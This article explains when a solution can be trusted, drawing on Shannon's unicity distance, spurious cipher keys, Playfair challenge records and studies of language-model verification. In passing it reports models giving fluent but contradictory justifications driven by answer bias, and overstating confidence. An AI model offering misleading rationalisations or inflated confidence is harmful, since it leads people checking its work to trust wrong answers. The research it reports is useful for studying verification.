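# How the number of plausible solutions to a problem affects whether an automated result can be verified

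## What it means for an answer to check itself

People usually check a solution against an outside source, such as an answer key, a colleague who already knows the answer, or the person who set the problem. Many problems have no such source. The author of an old cipher is dead, or nobody has proved the theorem before, so a reader has only the problem and the solution to go on. That is sometimes enough, depending largely on how many wrong answers would have looked just as good. This matters more now that large language models produce solutions faster than people can check them.

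*Cryptography* (Stinson, 1995) gives a small example in which an answer fits all the evidence but may still be wrong. A shift cipher moves every letter of a message the same number of places along the alphabet, and that number is the key. An eavesdropper intercepts the text WNAJW and knows that the sender wrote in English and used a shift cipher. There are 26 possible keys. Moving each letter back one place gives VMZIV, and nearly all the other keys also give nonsense. But moving back five places gives "river", and moving back 22 places gives "arena". "River" is the more common word, so it is the better guess, but the eavesdropper cannot confirm that the sender wrote it. More computing power would not help, because both keys account for the whole text.

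Each of the 26 readings is a candidate, an answer that someone could propose before any testing. The test is the procedure for deciding whether a candidate fits the problem, which here means checking whether the decoded letters make an English word. A candidate that passes is a fit, whether or not it is right. "River" and "arena" are both fits, but one of them is a false fit, meaning that it passes and is wrong. An answer is self-certifying when passing the test is itself strong evidence that it is right, without an answer key or confirmation from the problem's maker. Neither "river" nor "arena" is self-certifying. If the message had been a line longer, the wrong key would almost certainly have turned the rest into nonsense, and the surviving reading would have been self-certifying.

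Stinson adds that double readings of this kind are moderately difficult to find, even at five letters. So someone who decodes an ordinary five-letter shift cipher into a word already has fairly good evidence that the word is right, and can strengthen it in a minute by trying all 26 keys to see whether another also gives a word. Most ciphers have too many keys to try them all, so the number of rival readings has to be worked out another way.

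### Possible, fitting and right answers

The number of possible answers, the number that fit, and the number that are right can differ even in ordinary problems, and they are easy to confuse.

| Problem | Possible answers | Answers that fit | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNAJW, read as a shift cipher | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| A yes/no question, with nothing to check the reply against | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A long message in a simple substitution cipher | about 400 septillion | almost always 1 | 1 |
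| An essay question | no practical limit | very many | many |

A correct answer to a yes/no question is weak evidence of knowledge, because there are only two possible answers. Both fit the question, so someone who knows nothing is right half the time. (The chance of getting a correct answer without solving the problem is called the guess rate.) *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions, each pair asking for the same comparison in both directions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, which looks like knowledge. But when asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. A bias towards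 "no" explains much of this pattern, and the correct answers alone could not have revealed it.

A long cryptogram is at the other extreme. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for some letter, in any arrangement, and there are about 400 septillion arrangements (a 4 followed by 26 zeros), too many to find the right one by guessing. A decipherment of a long message is convincing because the key has to make sense of every line at once. Beyond a certain length, which cryptographers call the unicity distance, we would expect no wrong key to do this. The large number of possible keys weakens the evidence, because it allows more false fits. If the sender of WNAJW had used simple substitution instead of a shift, the evidence for any one reading would be much weaker. The message could be any five-letter word whose first and last letters match and whose letters otherwise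 all differ, so "tight", "eagle" and "dread" would fit as well as "river" and "arena".

When a problem has few possible answers, the right one is easy to guess. A fitting answer is convincing when there are a great many possible answers and only a few of them fit. Although "there are only a few answers" could describe both cases, only the second gives a reason to trust the result. People who give ciphers to machines already use this distinction. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, told the model to avoid ciphers that "could support many plausible answers".

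An essay question has many right answers. Two essays on the causes of a war can disagree and both deserve full marks, so having many acceptable answers is not suspicious in itself. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon lists "a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution", together with a mechanical way of applying it, first among the marks of a well-structured problem. Essays have neither, which makes them hard to verify. Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Even a tiny task can have some of this difficulty. In his example, "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players helps the checker, but a name that isn't on the list still needs checking.

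### Exact tests and partial tests

Sudoku shows that an answer can be verified even when many others would also fit. A solution is any grid that keeps the printed digits and has each digit once in every row, column and box. If the setter prints too few digits and fifty grids meet those conditions, all fifty are right. This is an exact test, meaning that any answer that passes is right by definition. Primality proofs can be verified regardless of the number of alternatives too. Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but John D. Cook explains in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) that the computation can produce a certificate that anyone can verify quickly. A verified certificate proves that the number is prime, however many other certificates might exist.

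A partial test checks only for a sign of success, so wrong answers can pass it and right ones can fail. Checking that decoded text reads as English is a partial test, because the eavesdropper wants to know what the sender wrote. Unit tests for software are also partial. They run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, without looking at how the program works. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated attempts by language models, therefore warns that unit tests can accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same distinction, calling a proof checker an "oracle verifier" and calling unit tests and language models acting as judges "imperfect" ones.

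The number of answers that would pass a test matters mainly when the test is partial, meaning that it checks for some feature of a right answer but doesn't define success. Passing a partial test shows that an answer is right if no wrong answer would pass, but it is very weak evidence if a thousand wrong answers would. The same test can be conclusive in one case and weak in another. Checking that a decryption reads as English can confirm the solution to a page of cipher, but not to five letters of it, because many wrong solutions would also read as English.

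Whether a test is exact also depends on which question it is taken to answer. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, set OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to work on open conjectures in geometric analysis and verified its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every step. Two of the answers were correct for the problems as written, but only because the written statements had left out conditions. One statement allowed a parameter to be zero, which left the equation with no real condition to impose and made the problem trivial. Neither answer solved what the mathematicians who posed the conjecture had in mind, so the researchers removed both from their count. Lean's check is exact for the formal statement but gives only partial evidence about the conjecture that statement is meant to express. For this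 reason the team also had one model translate each Lean statement back into literal English and a separate model compare the result with the source.

### When a machine produces the answer

These distinctions also apply to people, who have long produced false fits when solving puzzles. Automated solving can make false fits more common, partly because another attempt takes so little effort. *Large Language Monkeys* reports experiments that drew 10,000 samples for each of a set of mathematics problems, and for many problems correct solutions were present but rare. Repeated attempts help when the test is exact, because the solver can continue until an answer passes, but with a partial test each attempt is also another chance of a false fit.

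Stroebl and colleagues worked out that repeated attempts do not lower the chance that an answer which passes is wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling that no amount of computing can raise. They took programs that had passed the rather thin unit tests of HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks, and ran them against a much fuller set. Weaker models had more false passes, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the fuller ones. When the researchers applied a penalty for each false pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even assuming free computing.

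A similar pattern appears in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) let the open-weight model Qwen3-8B attempt each problem up to eight times, and an automatic checker compared its answers to a reference. Three mathematicians with doctorates then read 100 passing responses from each of three groups, without knowing which group a response came from. They judged 28% of the responses to be wrong when the first pass came within two attempts, 35% when it came on the third or fourth, and 49% when it came on the fifth to eighth. The late passes come from harder problems, so the rise is not due to the number of attempts alone. Whatever the cause, a pass after many failures deserves less trust than an immediate one, and someone who receives only the finished answer can't tell how many failures came before it. A second model might not have caught the problem either. Two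 model judges, reading larger samples, judged 24% and 13% of the responses in the last group to be wrong.

Models also write fluent arguments for whatever they answer. In the geographical example, Gemini supported its "no" about the river by comparing hemispheres. For the reversed question, it argued instead that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Either argument sounds reasonable on its own. Arcuschin and colleagues found contradictions that followed a consistent bias in 0.04% to about 13% of the question pairs, depending on the model. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best of them had a very low rate, so the finding is better evidence that plausible arguments for both sides occur than of how often they occur now.

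Explanations do affect the checker, at least when the checker is another model. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, sometimes with an explanation supporting that answer. Adding a plain justification lowered the average share of wrong answers the models rejected from 42% to 30%, and the share of right answers they rejected from 23% to 13%. The explanations made the models more willing to accept any answer, with no clear improvement in telling right from wrong. Empty filler text did not have this effect; the explanation had to support the particular answer. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected somewhat more wrong answers with explanations than without.

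A model's own confidence is also poor evidence that its answer is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and grading reward guessing over admitting ignorance, much as exams do for students. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question answering with models from six laboratories. In its "buried" condition, 167 wrong answers came with a numerical confidence, and for 120 of them (72%) it was about 80 out of 100 or higher. That share fell to about half under a provisional re-scoring, which reclassified some of the answers first marked wrong. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models the same multiple-choice answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage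 points higher when the answers were presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for it.

Models' stated confidence is sometimes informative. On the 200 questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two of 15 models matched their confidence to their results better than the human tester did, although the most accurate model was not the best at this. Khaitan and colleagues also found some use for forecasts that were far too optimistic. Before attempting 87 open conjectures, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself an average 62% chance of success on each, but it solved only nine, or 10%. It solved four of the 17 problems where it had put its chances at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Its ranking could therefore help a mathematician choose which problems to give it. The forecasts don't establish whether a finished proof is correct, and the team relied on Lean and the geometric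 analysts among its own members to check that.

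## How Shannon's theory counts the wrong answers that also fit

For many ciphers, we can estimate how many wrong answers would fit even if no one has found the right one yet. The American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He imagined an eavesdropper who has unlimited time and knows the language and the type of cipher, but not the key. If this eavesdropper still can't settle something, the evidence must be insufficient, because more time wouldn't help.

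Before intercepting anything, the eavesdropper knows only how likely each message and each key is in general. The ciphertext then rules out some combinations of message and key and makes others more likely. Shannon wrote that with 50 letters of a simple substitution cipher, a single message usually has nearly all the probability, while with 15 letters many messages remain about equally likely.

### Entropy and redundancy

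Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. For N equally likely outcomes, this is log₂ N, so a coin toss has one bit. A shift cipher has 26 keys, so the entropy of its key, written H(K), is log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. A simple substitution cipher has 26! keys (26 × 25 × … × 1), so its H(K) is log₂(26!), or about 88.4 bits.

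A language has entropy too. If English letters were random and equally common, each would carry 4.7 bits. They carry much less because readers can partly predict them. After a q, for example, the u adds almost nothing. Hellman (1977), in *An Extension of the Shannon Theory Approach to Cryptography*, put the figure at 1.5 bits a letter. The difference, 3.2 bits a letter, is the redundancy, D.

Redundancy determines how rare meaningful text is. There are 2^(4.7n) strings of n letters, and about 2^(1.5n) of them read as English, a share of 2^(−3.2n). At 20 letters, about a billion of the 2 × 10^28 possible strings are meaningful. A random string of that length almost never makes sense, but a solver can choose among the many strings that 26! keys produce.

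### Counting spurious keys

A spurious key is a wrong key that still turns the ciphertext into meaningful text. Counting these keys exactly is infeasible for most real ciphers, so Shannon instead analysed an idealised "random cipher", in which a wrong key decrypts the ciphertext into a random string. This is a reasonable approximation because wrong keys usually produce gibberish.

Hellman turned the idea into a short calculation. He assumed that all keys are equally likely, that all meaningful texts are equally likely, and that nobody sends a meaningless one. There are 2^H(K) keys, and all but one are wrong. Each wrong key has a probability of 2^(−nD) of producing meaningful text, so

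expected spurious keys = (2^H(K) − 1) × 2^(−nD) ≈ 2^(H(K) − nD).

The exponent is the key's entropy minus the redundancy of the text. Shannon had reached the same expression by tracking the eavesdropper's remaining uncertainty about the key, which he called equivocation. Equivocation starts at H(K) and falls by about D bits with each intercepted letter.

The exponent reaches zero when n = H(K)/D, a length called the unicity distance. At that length, the expected number of spurious keys is about one. Each further letter of English divides that number by 2^3.2, or roughly nine, so it is close to zero a few letters later.

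For simple substitution, the unicity distance is 88.4/3.2, or about 28 letters. At 20 letters the expected number of spurious keys is 2^(88.4 − 64) = 2^24.4, or about 22 million. It falls to 0.4 at 28 letters and about 10^-12 at 40. These figures agree fairly well with experience of real cryptograms. Shannon reported that it is usually easy to find several solutions at 20 letters, while at 30 there is nearly always only one. Hellman quotes the American codebreaker William Friedman as saying that practically every such message of 25 or more letters can be solved.

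The same division gives a distance for any cipher whose keys can be counted, including the Playfair cipher, which enciphers letters in pairs, and the 340-character cipher sent by the Zodiac killer. For a Vigenère cipher, which applies a repeating series of shifts, Pommerening's *Theoretical Security* gives a distance of 1.5 letters for each shift in the series. If the series never repeats and every shift is random, each letter adds 4.7 bits of new key but only 3.2 bits of redundancy, so no length of text is enough to identify the message. This cipher is the one-time pad, and every message of the right length fits its ciphertext.

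Shannon saw that the count could help settle disputes about whether an analyst had found a message or read one into the text. He mentioned the ciphers that people claimed to have found in Shakespeare. He wrote that a solution is trustworthy if the proposed system and key solve much more text than the unicity distance, but "highly suspicious" if the text is only about that long or shorter.

### How tolerance adds false fits

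Solvers often correct what look like the sender's mistakes, skip a symbol, or choose between two values for the same sign. The freedom to make these exceptions is the solution's tolerance. Each choice works like extra key, because the solver can make it in whatever way produces sensible text. The tolerance, measured in bits, can therefore be added to H(K).

Suppose that someone solving a 28-letter substitution cipher may replace any three letters of the ciphertext. There are 3,276 ways to choose the three positions and 25³ = 15,625 ways to fill them with different letters, which gives about 51 million sets of changes, or 25.6 bits. (Also allowing fewer than three changes adds very little.) Adding this to the 88.4 bits for the key gives 114 bits, and the expected number of false fits rises from 0.4 to about 22 million. Allowing three corrections therefore makes the 28-letter message as ambiguous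 as a 20-letter message with no corrections.

| Length of message | Expected false fits, no changes | Expected false fits, up to three changes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 letters | 22 million | 390 trillion |
| 28 letters | 0.4 | 22 million |
| 36 letters | 0.000000008 | 0.9 |
| 40 letters | 0.000000000001 | 0.0002 |

The last column counts combinations of a key and a set of changes, many of which produce the same text. Some produce harmless variants of the right answer, such as "rider" for "river". Even so, with corrections allowed, the solver needs about 36 letters to reach the point it would otherwise reach with 28.

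A fixed number of corrections matters less as the text gets longer, but permission to correct a fixed proportion of the letters may not. If the solver may change one letter in every block of five, there are 126 options for each block, or about 1.4 bits a letter. That leaves 1.8 bits of redundancy a letter, and the unicity distance grows to 49 letters. If the solver may change three letters in every five, the options come to about 3.5 bits a letter. This exceeds the redundancy of English, so a solution under that rule would be worthless as evidence even if it covered an entire book.

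Uncertainty about the type of cipher also counts as tolerance. Shannon treated the type as the first part of the key. A thousand equally likely types, with as many keys each as simple substitution, would add only 10 bits to the key, so the eavesdropper would need about three more letters of ciphertext. He added that the eavesdropper's initial probabilities can be quite rough, because they enter the calculation as logarithms and only extreme errors matter. But this works only if someone can list the types. A solver who makes up a rule after studying the ciphertext has chosen it from a set that nobody has counted, so 10 bits could greatly understate the added uncertainty.

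### From a count to a degree of confidence

The expected number of false fits doesn't by itself give the chance that a particular fit is right. The solver may have been looking in the wrong place, for instance by trying substitution keys on a message in some other cipher. Let p be the probability that the right answer is among the candidates at all, and let m be the expected number of false fits. The candidates then contain, on average, p right fits and m false ones, so the expected share of fits that are right is

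p / (p + m).

Suppose we have 200 similar ciphers with p = 0.5, so that the right answer is among the candidates for 100 of them. If m = 0.01, we expect two false fits across all 200 ciphers, so 100 of the 102 fits are right, or 98%. If m = 1, we expect 200 false fits, so only 100 of the 300 fits are right, or 33%. At the unicity distance, m is about 1, and a fit is more likely to be wrong than right. This is why Shannon wanted considerably more text than the unicity distance.

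The formula assumes that the right answer passes the test whenever it is among the candidates, and that false fits are equally common whether it is there or not. It also assumes that there is no other reason to prefer one fit to another. p must be judged without looking at the fit, because an impressive solution tempts people to decide afterwards that the method was plausible all along.

The result is also a ratio of two averages, which differs slightly from the chance that a single reported answer is right. If the solver picks one fit at random for each cipher that has any, and false fits occur independently, the 33% becomes 39% and the 98% hardly changes.

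With enough text, even strong doubts about the method stop mattering. If a sceptic has good reason to think there was only one chance in a million that the sender used simple substitution, a fit to the 40-letter message with no changes is still almost certainly right, because m is 10^-12. If the solver may change three letters, however, m rises to about 0.0002, and the sceptic should give the fit only about a 0.5% chance of being right. Someone who began with p = 0.5 should still be almost certain of it.

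A finer calculation can account for some solutions fitting better than others. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper published long after his death, multiplied the initial odds on a key by a factor for each piece of evidence. The factor is the probability of the observed letter if the key is right, divided by its probability if the key is wrong. In his Vigenère example, the odds on one letter of the key being B start at 1 to 25. If it is B, the first ciphertext letter decodes to C, which is uncommon in English, so the odds are multiplied by 0.54. The next letter multiplies them by 1.7. After two letters the odds are about 1 to 27, close to where they began, so a convincing result requires many letters.

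### Wrong keys and wrong readings

Hellman's formula counts keys, but most people who solve a cipher want the message. Keys that differ only in letters the message never uses decrypt the ciphertext to the same message. Lin's *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, first posted in 2024, gives the example of ATTACKATDAWN, which has seven different letters. The other 19 letters of the key can be in any order without changing the ciphertext, so only 31.6 of the key's 88.4 bits affect the result.

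The distance is shorter if we count only the part of the key that a message uses. According to the course notes *Information Theory* (2005), a 30-letter message contains 14 different letters on average, so its effective key is about 59.5 bits. With a redundancy of 2.7 bits a letter, the notes give a distance of about 22 letters instead of 28.

Lin also measured the effect directly. The sender encrypts a passage from one of six well-known novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and the eavesdropper owns the same books. A substitution cipher hides which letters the sender used but not where they repeat. EYE and DID have the same pattern of repeats, so either could produce the same ciphertext. The eavesdropper can therefore identify a passage only if no other passage in the books shares its pattern. Lin checked every passage of 10 to 24 letters. At 18 letters, 99.2% of the 2.8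 million distinct passages had a unique pattern. Each of those passages still had at least 40,320 keys that fitted it, because at least eight letters of the alphabet did not appear in it.

Eighteen letters may still be too few for an ordinary cryptogram. Lin's eavesdropper has a complete list of possible messages, and checking a reading against that list is a much stricter test than checking whether it is English. At 1.5 bits a letter, there would be about 134 million meaningful texts of 18 letters, nearly 50 times as many as in the six novels. If those texts share patterns as often as the passages did, the expected number of rival readings for each message rises from about 0.01 to about 0.4. That is closer to Shannon's experience that 20-letter cryptograms usually have several solutions.

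Lin then generated artificial text from public tables of English letter sequences, to see whether simple statistics could predict the results. The recovery rate for text based on four-letter sequences was within 1.6 percentage points of the true rate at every length. But at 18 letters, 0.4% of the artificial passages had a rival, compared with 0.8% of the real ones. Real books repeat phrases, which creates rivals that short letter sequences don't capture.

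### How reliable the estimate is

The unicity distance depends on the entropy of English, which nobody knows exactly. Stinson's textbook gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits a letter, and the middle value gives a distance of 25 letters. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) measures the entropy with large language models, which assign a probability to each next piece of text. It reports an average of 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) for each piece of three or four characters, or roughly one bit a character. That would give a distance of about 24 letters. For long stretches of ordinary prose, the uncertainty about entropy therefore changes the distance by only a few letters.

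Short texts are more of a problem, because the low entropy figures assume that the reader has plenty of earlier text to help predict the next letter. Shannon used a redundancy of 0.7 decimal digits, or 2.3 bits, per letter, based on patterns extending over about eight letters. With the full key, this gives 38 letters. He wrote "about 30" in his summary because he mistakenly gave log₁₀(26!) as about 20. An earlier memorandum contains the same sentence, and its editors' preface, published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research, gives the correct value as about 27. Shannon's more careful calculation counted only the part of the key in use and came to about 27 letters. The standard figure of 28 seems to work partly because it counts too much key but also assumes too much redundancy for so short a text, and these errors offset each other.

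The errors don't cancel for the shift cipher. The formula gives a distance of 1.5 letters, but Pommerening notes that the real figure is nearer five. A five-letter message such as WNAJW shows why. Suppose that English has 10,000 five-letter words, out of 11.9 million possible five-letter strings. Each of the 25 wrong shifts then has about one chance in 1,200 of giving a word, so about 2% of such messages should have a second reading, compared with 0.04% according to the formula. Double readings are uncommon on either estimate, but for very short texts it is safer to count words than to rely on the long-run entropy of English.

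The number of spurious keys also depends on the cipher's structure. Hellman proved that when all keys are equally likely and all meaningful messages are equally likely, a cipher with key entropy H(K) and message length n has an expected number of spurious keys of at least 2^(H(K) − nD) − 1, where D is the language's redundancy per character. The random cipher comes close to this minimum, so it is close to the worst choice for keeping a secret and close to the best case for checking a solution. A real cipher may have many more wrong keys that fit.

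A feature that every candidate solution shares can't help to choose between them, even if it looks striking in the finished solution. Hellman's extreme example is an invented language in which every letter comes three times in a row and the choice of letters is otherwise random, as in FFFXXXLLL. The language is highly redundant, but every substitution key turns one valid sentence into another, so an eavesdropper could read a million letters and be no closer to the key. Transposition ciphers, which shuffle the letters of a message, have a milder form of the same problem. Shuffling doesn't change how common E is, so a normal share of Es is no evidence for any particular way of unshuffling the letters. Hellman estimated that this effect lowers the useful redundancy from 3.2 to 2.67 bits and lengthens the unicity distance by a factor of 1.2. Shuffling whole words lengthens it by a factor of 4.4.

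The count is also an average. In the random-cipher model this hardly matters at 40 letters, because with an expected 10^-12 spurious keys, even one is very unlikely. But *Comment on "Exposed-Key Weakness of Alpha-Eta"* (2007) points out that Shannon's estimate applies to a collection of idealised ciphers. A particular cipher generally has no exact length at which its solution becomes unique, and the chance of picking a wrong key at a given length is extremely difficult to calculate. Shannon warned that the average can also mislead when messages come from a mixture of sources. If half the messages are ordinary prose and half are tables of figures, the average may not describe either kind.

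### The effort of finding the key

A unique answer may still be impossible to find. Shannon calculated that a machine testing one substitution key every microsecond would take about three trillion years to reach the right one. People still solve these ciphers by hand, because they can test part of a key at a time. They can check a guess about a single letter against how often that letter occurs and which letters appear next to it. If each test could eliminate half of the remaining keys, 88 tests would be enough.

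Modern ciphers are designed to prevent this kind of piecemeal solution. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* lists a unicity distance of 18.8 characters for ordinary computer text encrypted with a 128-bit key. One short sentence is therefore enough in principle to determine the key, but nobody could search 2^128 keys to find it. Pommerening calls unicity distance a "very coarse measure" of a cipher's quality and says that modern cryptologists almost never use it.

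Checking a reported solution is easier than finding a key, because the checker only has to apply the proposed key and read the result. But the difficulty of finding keys means that a solver who has found no rival solution has only limited evidence that none exists. A 20-letter cryptogram may have several good readings, and someone who stops at the first will miss the others. Shannon's estimate of the number of false fits includes those that nobody has looked for.

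## Tests on ciphers whose answers were known

Researchers can check Shannon's estimate by encrypting a message themselves and giving a solver only the ciphertext. Because they know the original message, they can recognise a wrong decryption even when it reads well, and count how many wrong decryptions rank above the right one.

### Weaker tests of English let in more false fits

Ravi and Knight (2008), in *Attacking Decipherment Problems Optimally with Low-Order N-gram Models*, tested a program on simple substitution ciphers whose answers were known and which kept the spaces between words. The program had no dictionary or grammar and scored each possible text using letter statistics from 50 million words of English. The simplest version, a 1-gram model, used only how common each letter is, so "the fox" and "het oxf" scored the same. A 2-gram model also used the previous letter, which made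 "the fox" about 3,600 times as probable as "het oxf". A 3-gram model, which used the previous two letters, made it over five million times as probable.

Many earlier programs looked for a good key by trial and improvement, and could miss the best one. Ravi and Knight avoided this with integer programming, a method for finding the whole numbers that give the lowest total while obeying a set of rules. Their program makes a yes-or-no choice, at each point in the ciphertext, about every possible pair of neighbouring plaintext letters. The chosen pairs must join up into a single text, and each cipher letter must always stand for the same plaintext letter, which no other cipher letter can share. For the ciphertext QWBSQW, "decade" obeys the rules but "ababab" doesn't, because Q and B would both stand for A. Each pair's score is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the text with the lowest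 total is the most probable. A standard solver can find it without trying all 26! keys, because it can discard a group of keys after showing that none could beat the best text so far. For 32-letter ciphers, this took an average of 50 seconds with the 2-gram model and 450 seconds with the 3-gram model.

The program always finds the best-scoring key, and the right key is always among the candidates, so whenever the program returns a wrong text, a wrong key has scored at least as well as the right one. On a 52-letter cipher from a textbook, the best key under the 2-gram model got 21% of the letters wrong. Shannon's theory predicts practically no rival English readings at that length, and a human reader would have rejected the text. The program returned it because the 2-gram model measures only how plausible the pairs of letters are. An earlier method that also used a 2-gram model got 85% of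 the letters wrong on the same cipher, so most of the earlier errors came from the method itself and not from a shortage of evidence.

Shannon's formula can predict how much text each model needs. The key's entropy is 88.4 bits whichever model is used, but a weaker model captures less of the redundancy in English, so it needs more text.

| What the solver knows about English | Predicted unicity distance | What happened |
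|---|---|---|
| Frequency of single letters | 173 letters | 173 letters were generally not enough |
| 2-gram statistics | 74 letters | 21% error at 52 letters, 0.5% at 414 |
| 3-gram statistics | 50 letters | Worked well from 64 letters |
| As much as a human reader | about 25 letters | Agrees with codebreakers' experience |

Ravi and Knight tested 50 ciphers at each of several lengths up to 256 letters, and concluded that the predictions for their three models were "a bit too rosy". In *Unicity Points in Cryptanalysis* (1977), Cipher Deavours had similarly calculated a length of about 55 letters for a solver who uses only short letter sequences. Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, gets 63 by using a lower estimate of the redundancy. The formula therefore gives roughly the right length, but a solver should allow for needing more letters.

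The neural network in *ALICE* (2025) gave similar results. It often made five or more errors on ciphertexts of under 30 characters. By about 75 characters it made at most one error in over 90% of texts, and from about 150 it made none in about 95%. The shortest texts fall below the unicity distance or barely reach it, so errors there are unavoidable. At 75 characters a completely different reading is very unlikely, but a letter that appears only once may still be uncertain because only one word helps to identify it.

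### Playfair messages from 50 letters down to 26

A series of public challenges tested much shorter messages in the Playfair cipher, whose key is a grid of 25 letters, with J left out. Lasry, in *Solving a 40-Letter Playfair Challenge with CrypTool 2*, gives this example, built from the phrase HELLO WORLD:

```
HELOW
RDABC
FGIKM
NPQST
UVXYZ
```

To encrypt HIDE THE GOLD, the sender splits it into pairs and adds a Z to complete the last one: HI DE TH EG OL DZ. H and I are opposite corners of a rectangle, so the sender replaces each with the other corner in its own row, giving LF. D and E share a column, so the sender takes the letter below each, giving GD. O and L share a row, so the sender takes the letter to the right of each, giving WO. If there is no letter below or to the right, the sender takes the first letter of that column or row.

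There are 25! ways to fill the grid, but moving the top row to the bottom or the left column to the right doesn't affect the encryption. That leaves 24! different keys, or about 79 bits. Deavours put the unicity distance at 22.69 letters. His figure falls to 16.56 letters if the solver can assume that the bottom row is VWXYZ, as it often is when the sender builds the grid from a keyword.

*How we set new world records in breaking Playfair ciphertexts* (Dunin, Ekhall and colleagues, 2021) reports that before 2018, computer methods needed at least 60 letters to break a Playfair cipher with a random grid. Klaus Schmeh, who writes a blog about historical ciphers, then began setting shorter messages for his readers to solve. *New records for Playfair solutions* (Bean and Helm) gives the history of these challenges.

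| Letters | Message | Solver | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | While in Paris I received orders to report to General Foster | George Lasry | Same day |
| 40 | Meet you tomorrow at four twenty at market place | Nils Kopal | Same day |
| 30 | Take the last train to York on Sunday | Magnus Ekhall | 20 weeks |
| 28 | Stay where you are until Thursday | Magnus Ekhall | 9 weeks |
| 26 | Wait for further instructions | Konstantin Hamidullin | 25 days |

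Most of the solvers used simulated annealing. The program starts with a random key, makes small changes, and keeps those that improve the score, but sometimes accepts a worse key to avoid getting stuck. Even at 40 letters, false fits interfered with the search. Lasry describes a text beginning MEETYOU that appeared fourth in the program's list for a few seconds before higher-scoring wrong texts pushed it out. The solvers noticed it and told the program to look for those seven letters, and it quickly found the rest. In a comment under ScienceBlogs' *How to break a Playfair encryption* (2018), Lasry explained that scoring by sequences of three to five letters was even worse, because meaningless texts scored higher than the right one.

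Ekhall ran his program repeatedly for about a week on the 30-letter message. In ScienceBlogs' *Magnus Ekhall solves Playfair challenge and sets a new world record* (2019), he says that he found the answer by sifting through many logged texts, and that its score was not especially good. Some of this difficulty came from the scoring and not from a lack of evidence, because Bean and Helm later solved all five messages fairly quickly using statistics on eight-letter sequences.

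Hamidullin worked from phrases instead of keys. His program built English phrases two letters at a time and dropped any that used too many uncommon words or that no grid could produce. *Konstantin Hamidullin solves 26 letter Playfair challenge and sets new world record* (ScienceBlogs, 2019) reports that he offered "Wait for further instructions" only as a plausible option, and that Schmeh confirmed it. Hamidullin's grid had five empty squares, but the message and its ciphertext use none of the five missing letters, so all 120 ways of filling the squares give the same reading.

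### The 24-letter and 22-letter messages

Schmeh set a 24-letter message in January 2020, and a 22-letter one followed in August 2021. Readers proposed many solutions, but neither message had a confirmed one for years. The comments under ScienceBlogs' *Can you solve this Playfair cryptogram and set a new world record* (2020) include 29 wrong readings of the 24-letter message from a single reader, each with its key. One key produces the implausible "him cat code form a submarine". Hamidullin's suggestions were more plausible, and included "they say the liquor had gone", "he counted companion boats" and "he counted companion goats". Schmeh, who had the answer, replied that none of them was correct.

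Bean and Helm combined simulated annealing with a record of texts already tried, so that the program wouldn't keep returning to them. They scored the results with statistics on sequences of up to ten letters, but this didn't pick out a clear winner. They then divided the strings of letters into words in every possible way and scored the resulting sentences, about 4 billion for the 24-letter message and 1.8 billion for the 22-letter one. The vast majority were ungrammatical, but the better ones included:

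- **24 letters:** "we are creating a bold pilot", "gesture perhaps we can't do it", "hope might have asked aloud"
- **22 letters:** "firm developed the brief", "would everyone care for it", "the verdict would be half"

(Some of these are one letter short, to leave room for the padding letter that completes the last pair.) Bean and Helm found several of the phrases on websites, including "Firm developed the brief" from an architecture magazine. So a reading can match something a person really wrote and still be a false fit.

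To rank the sentences, Bean and Helm used two models of how often English words follow one another. One came from about 200,000 books. The other, CommonCrawl, came from about 24 terabytes of web text and needed a six-terabyte file. In June 2024 they sent Schmeh the million best sentences for each message under each model. He told them roughly where the intended texts ranked, and added that both messages might be relevant for a spy. After a long manual review, they settled on "Find dead drops below bridge" and "Money is hidden behind hut". (A dead drop is a place where spies leave things for each other.)

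| Scoring model | 26-letter message | 24-letter message | 22-letter message |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl word sequences | 1st | Top 2,000 | Top 5,000 |
| Word sequences from books | 1st | Not in the top million | Top 10,000 |
| Sequences of six or more letters | 1st | Below 50,000th | Below 50,000th |

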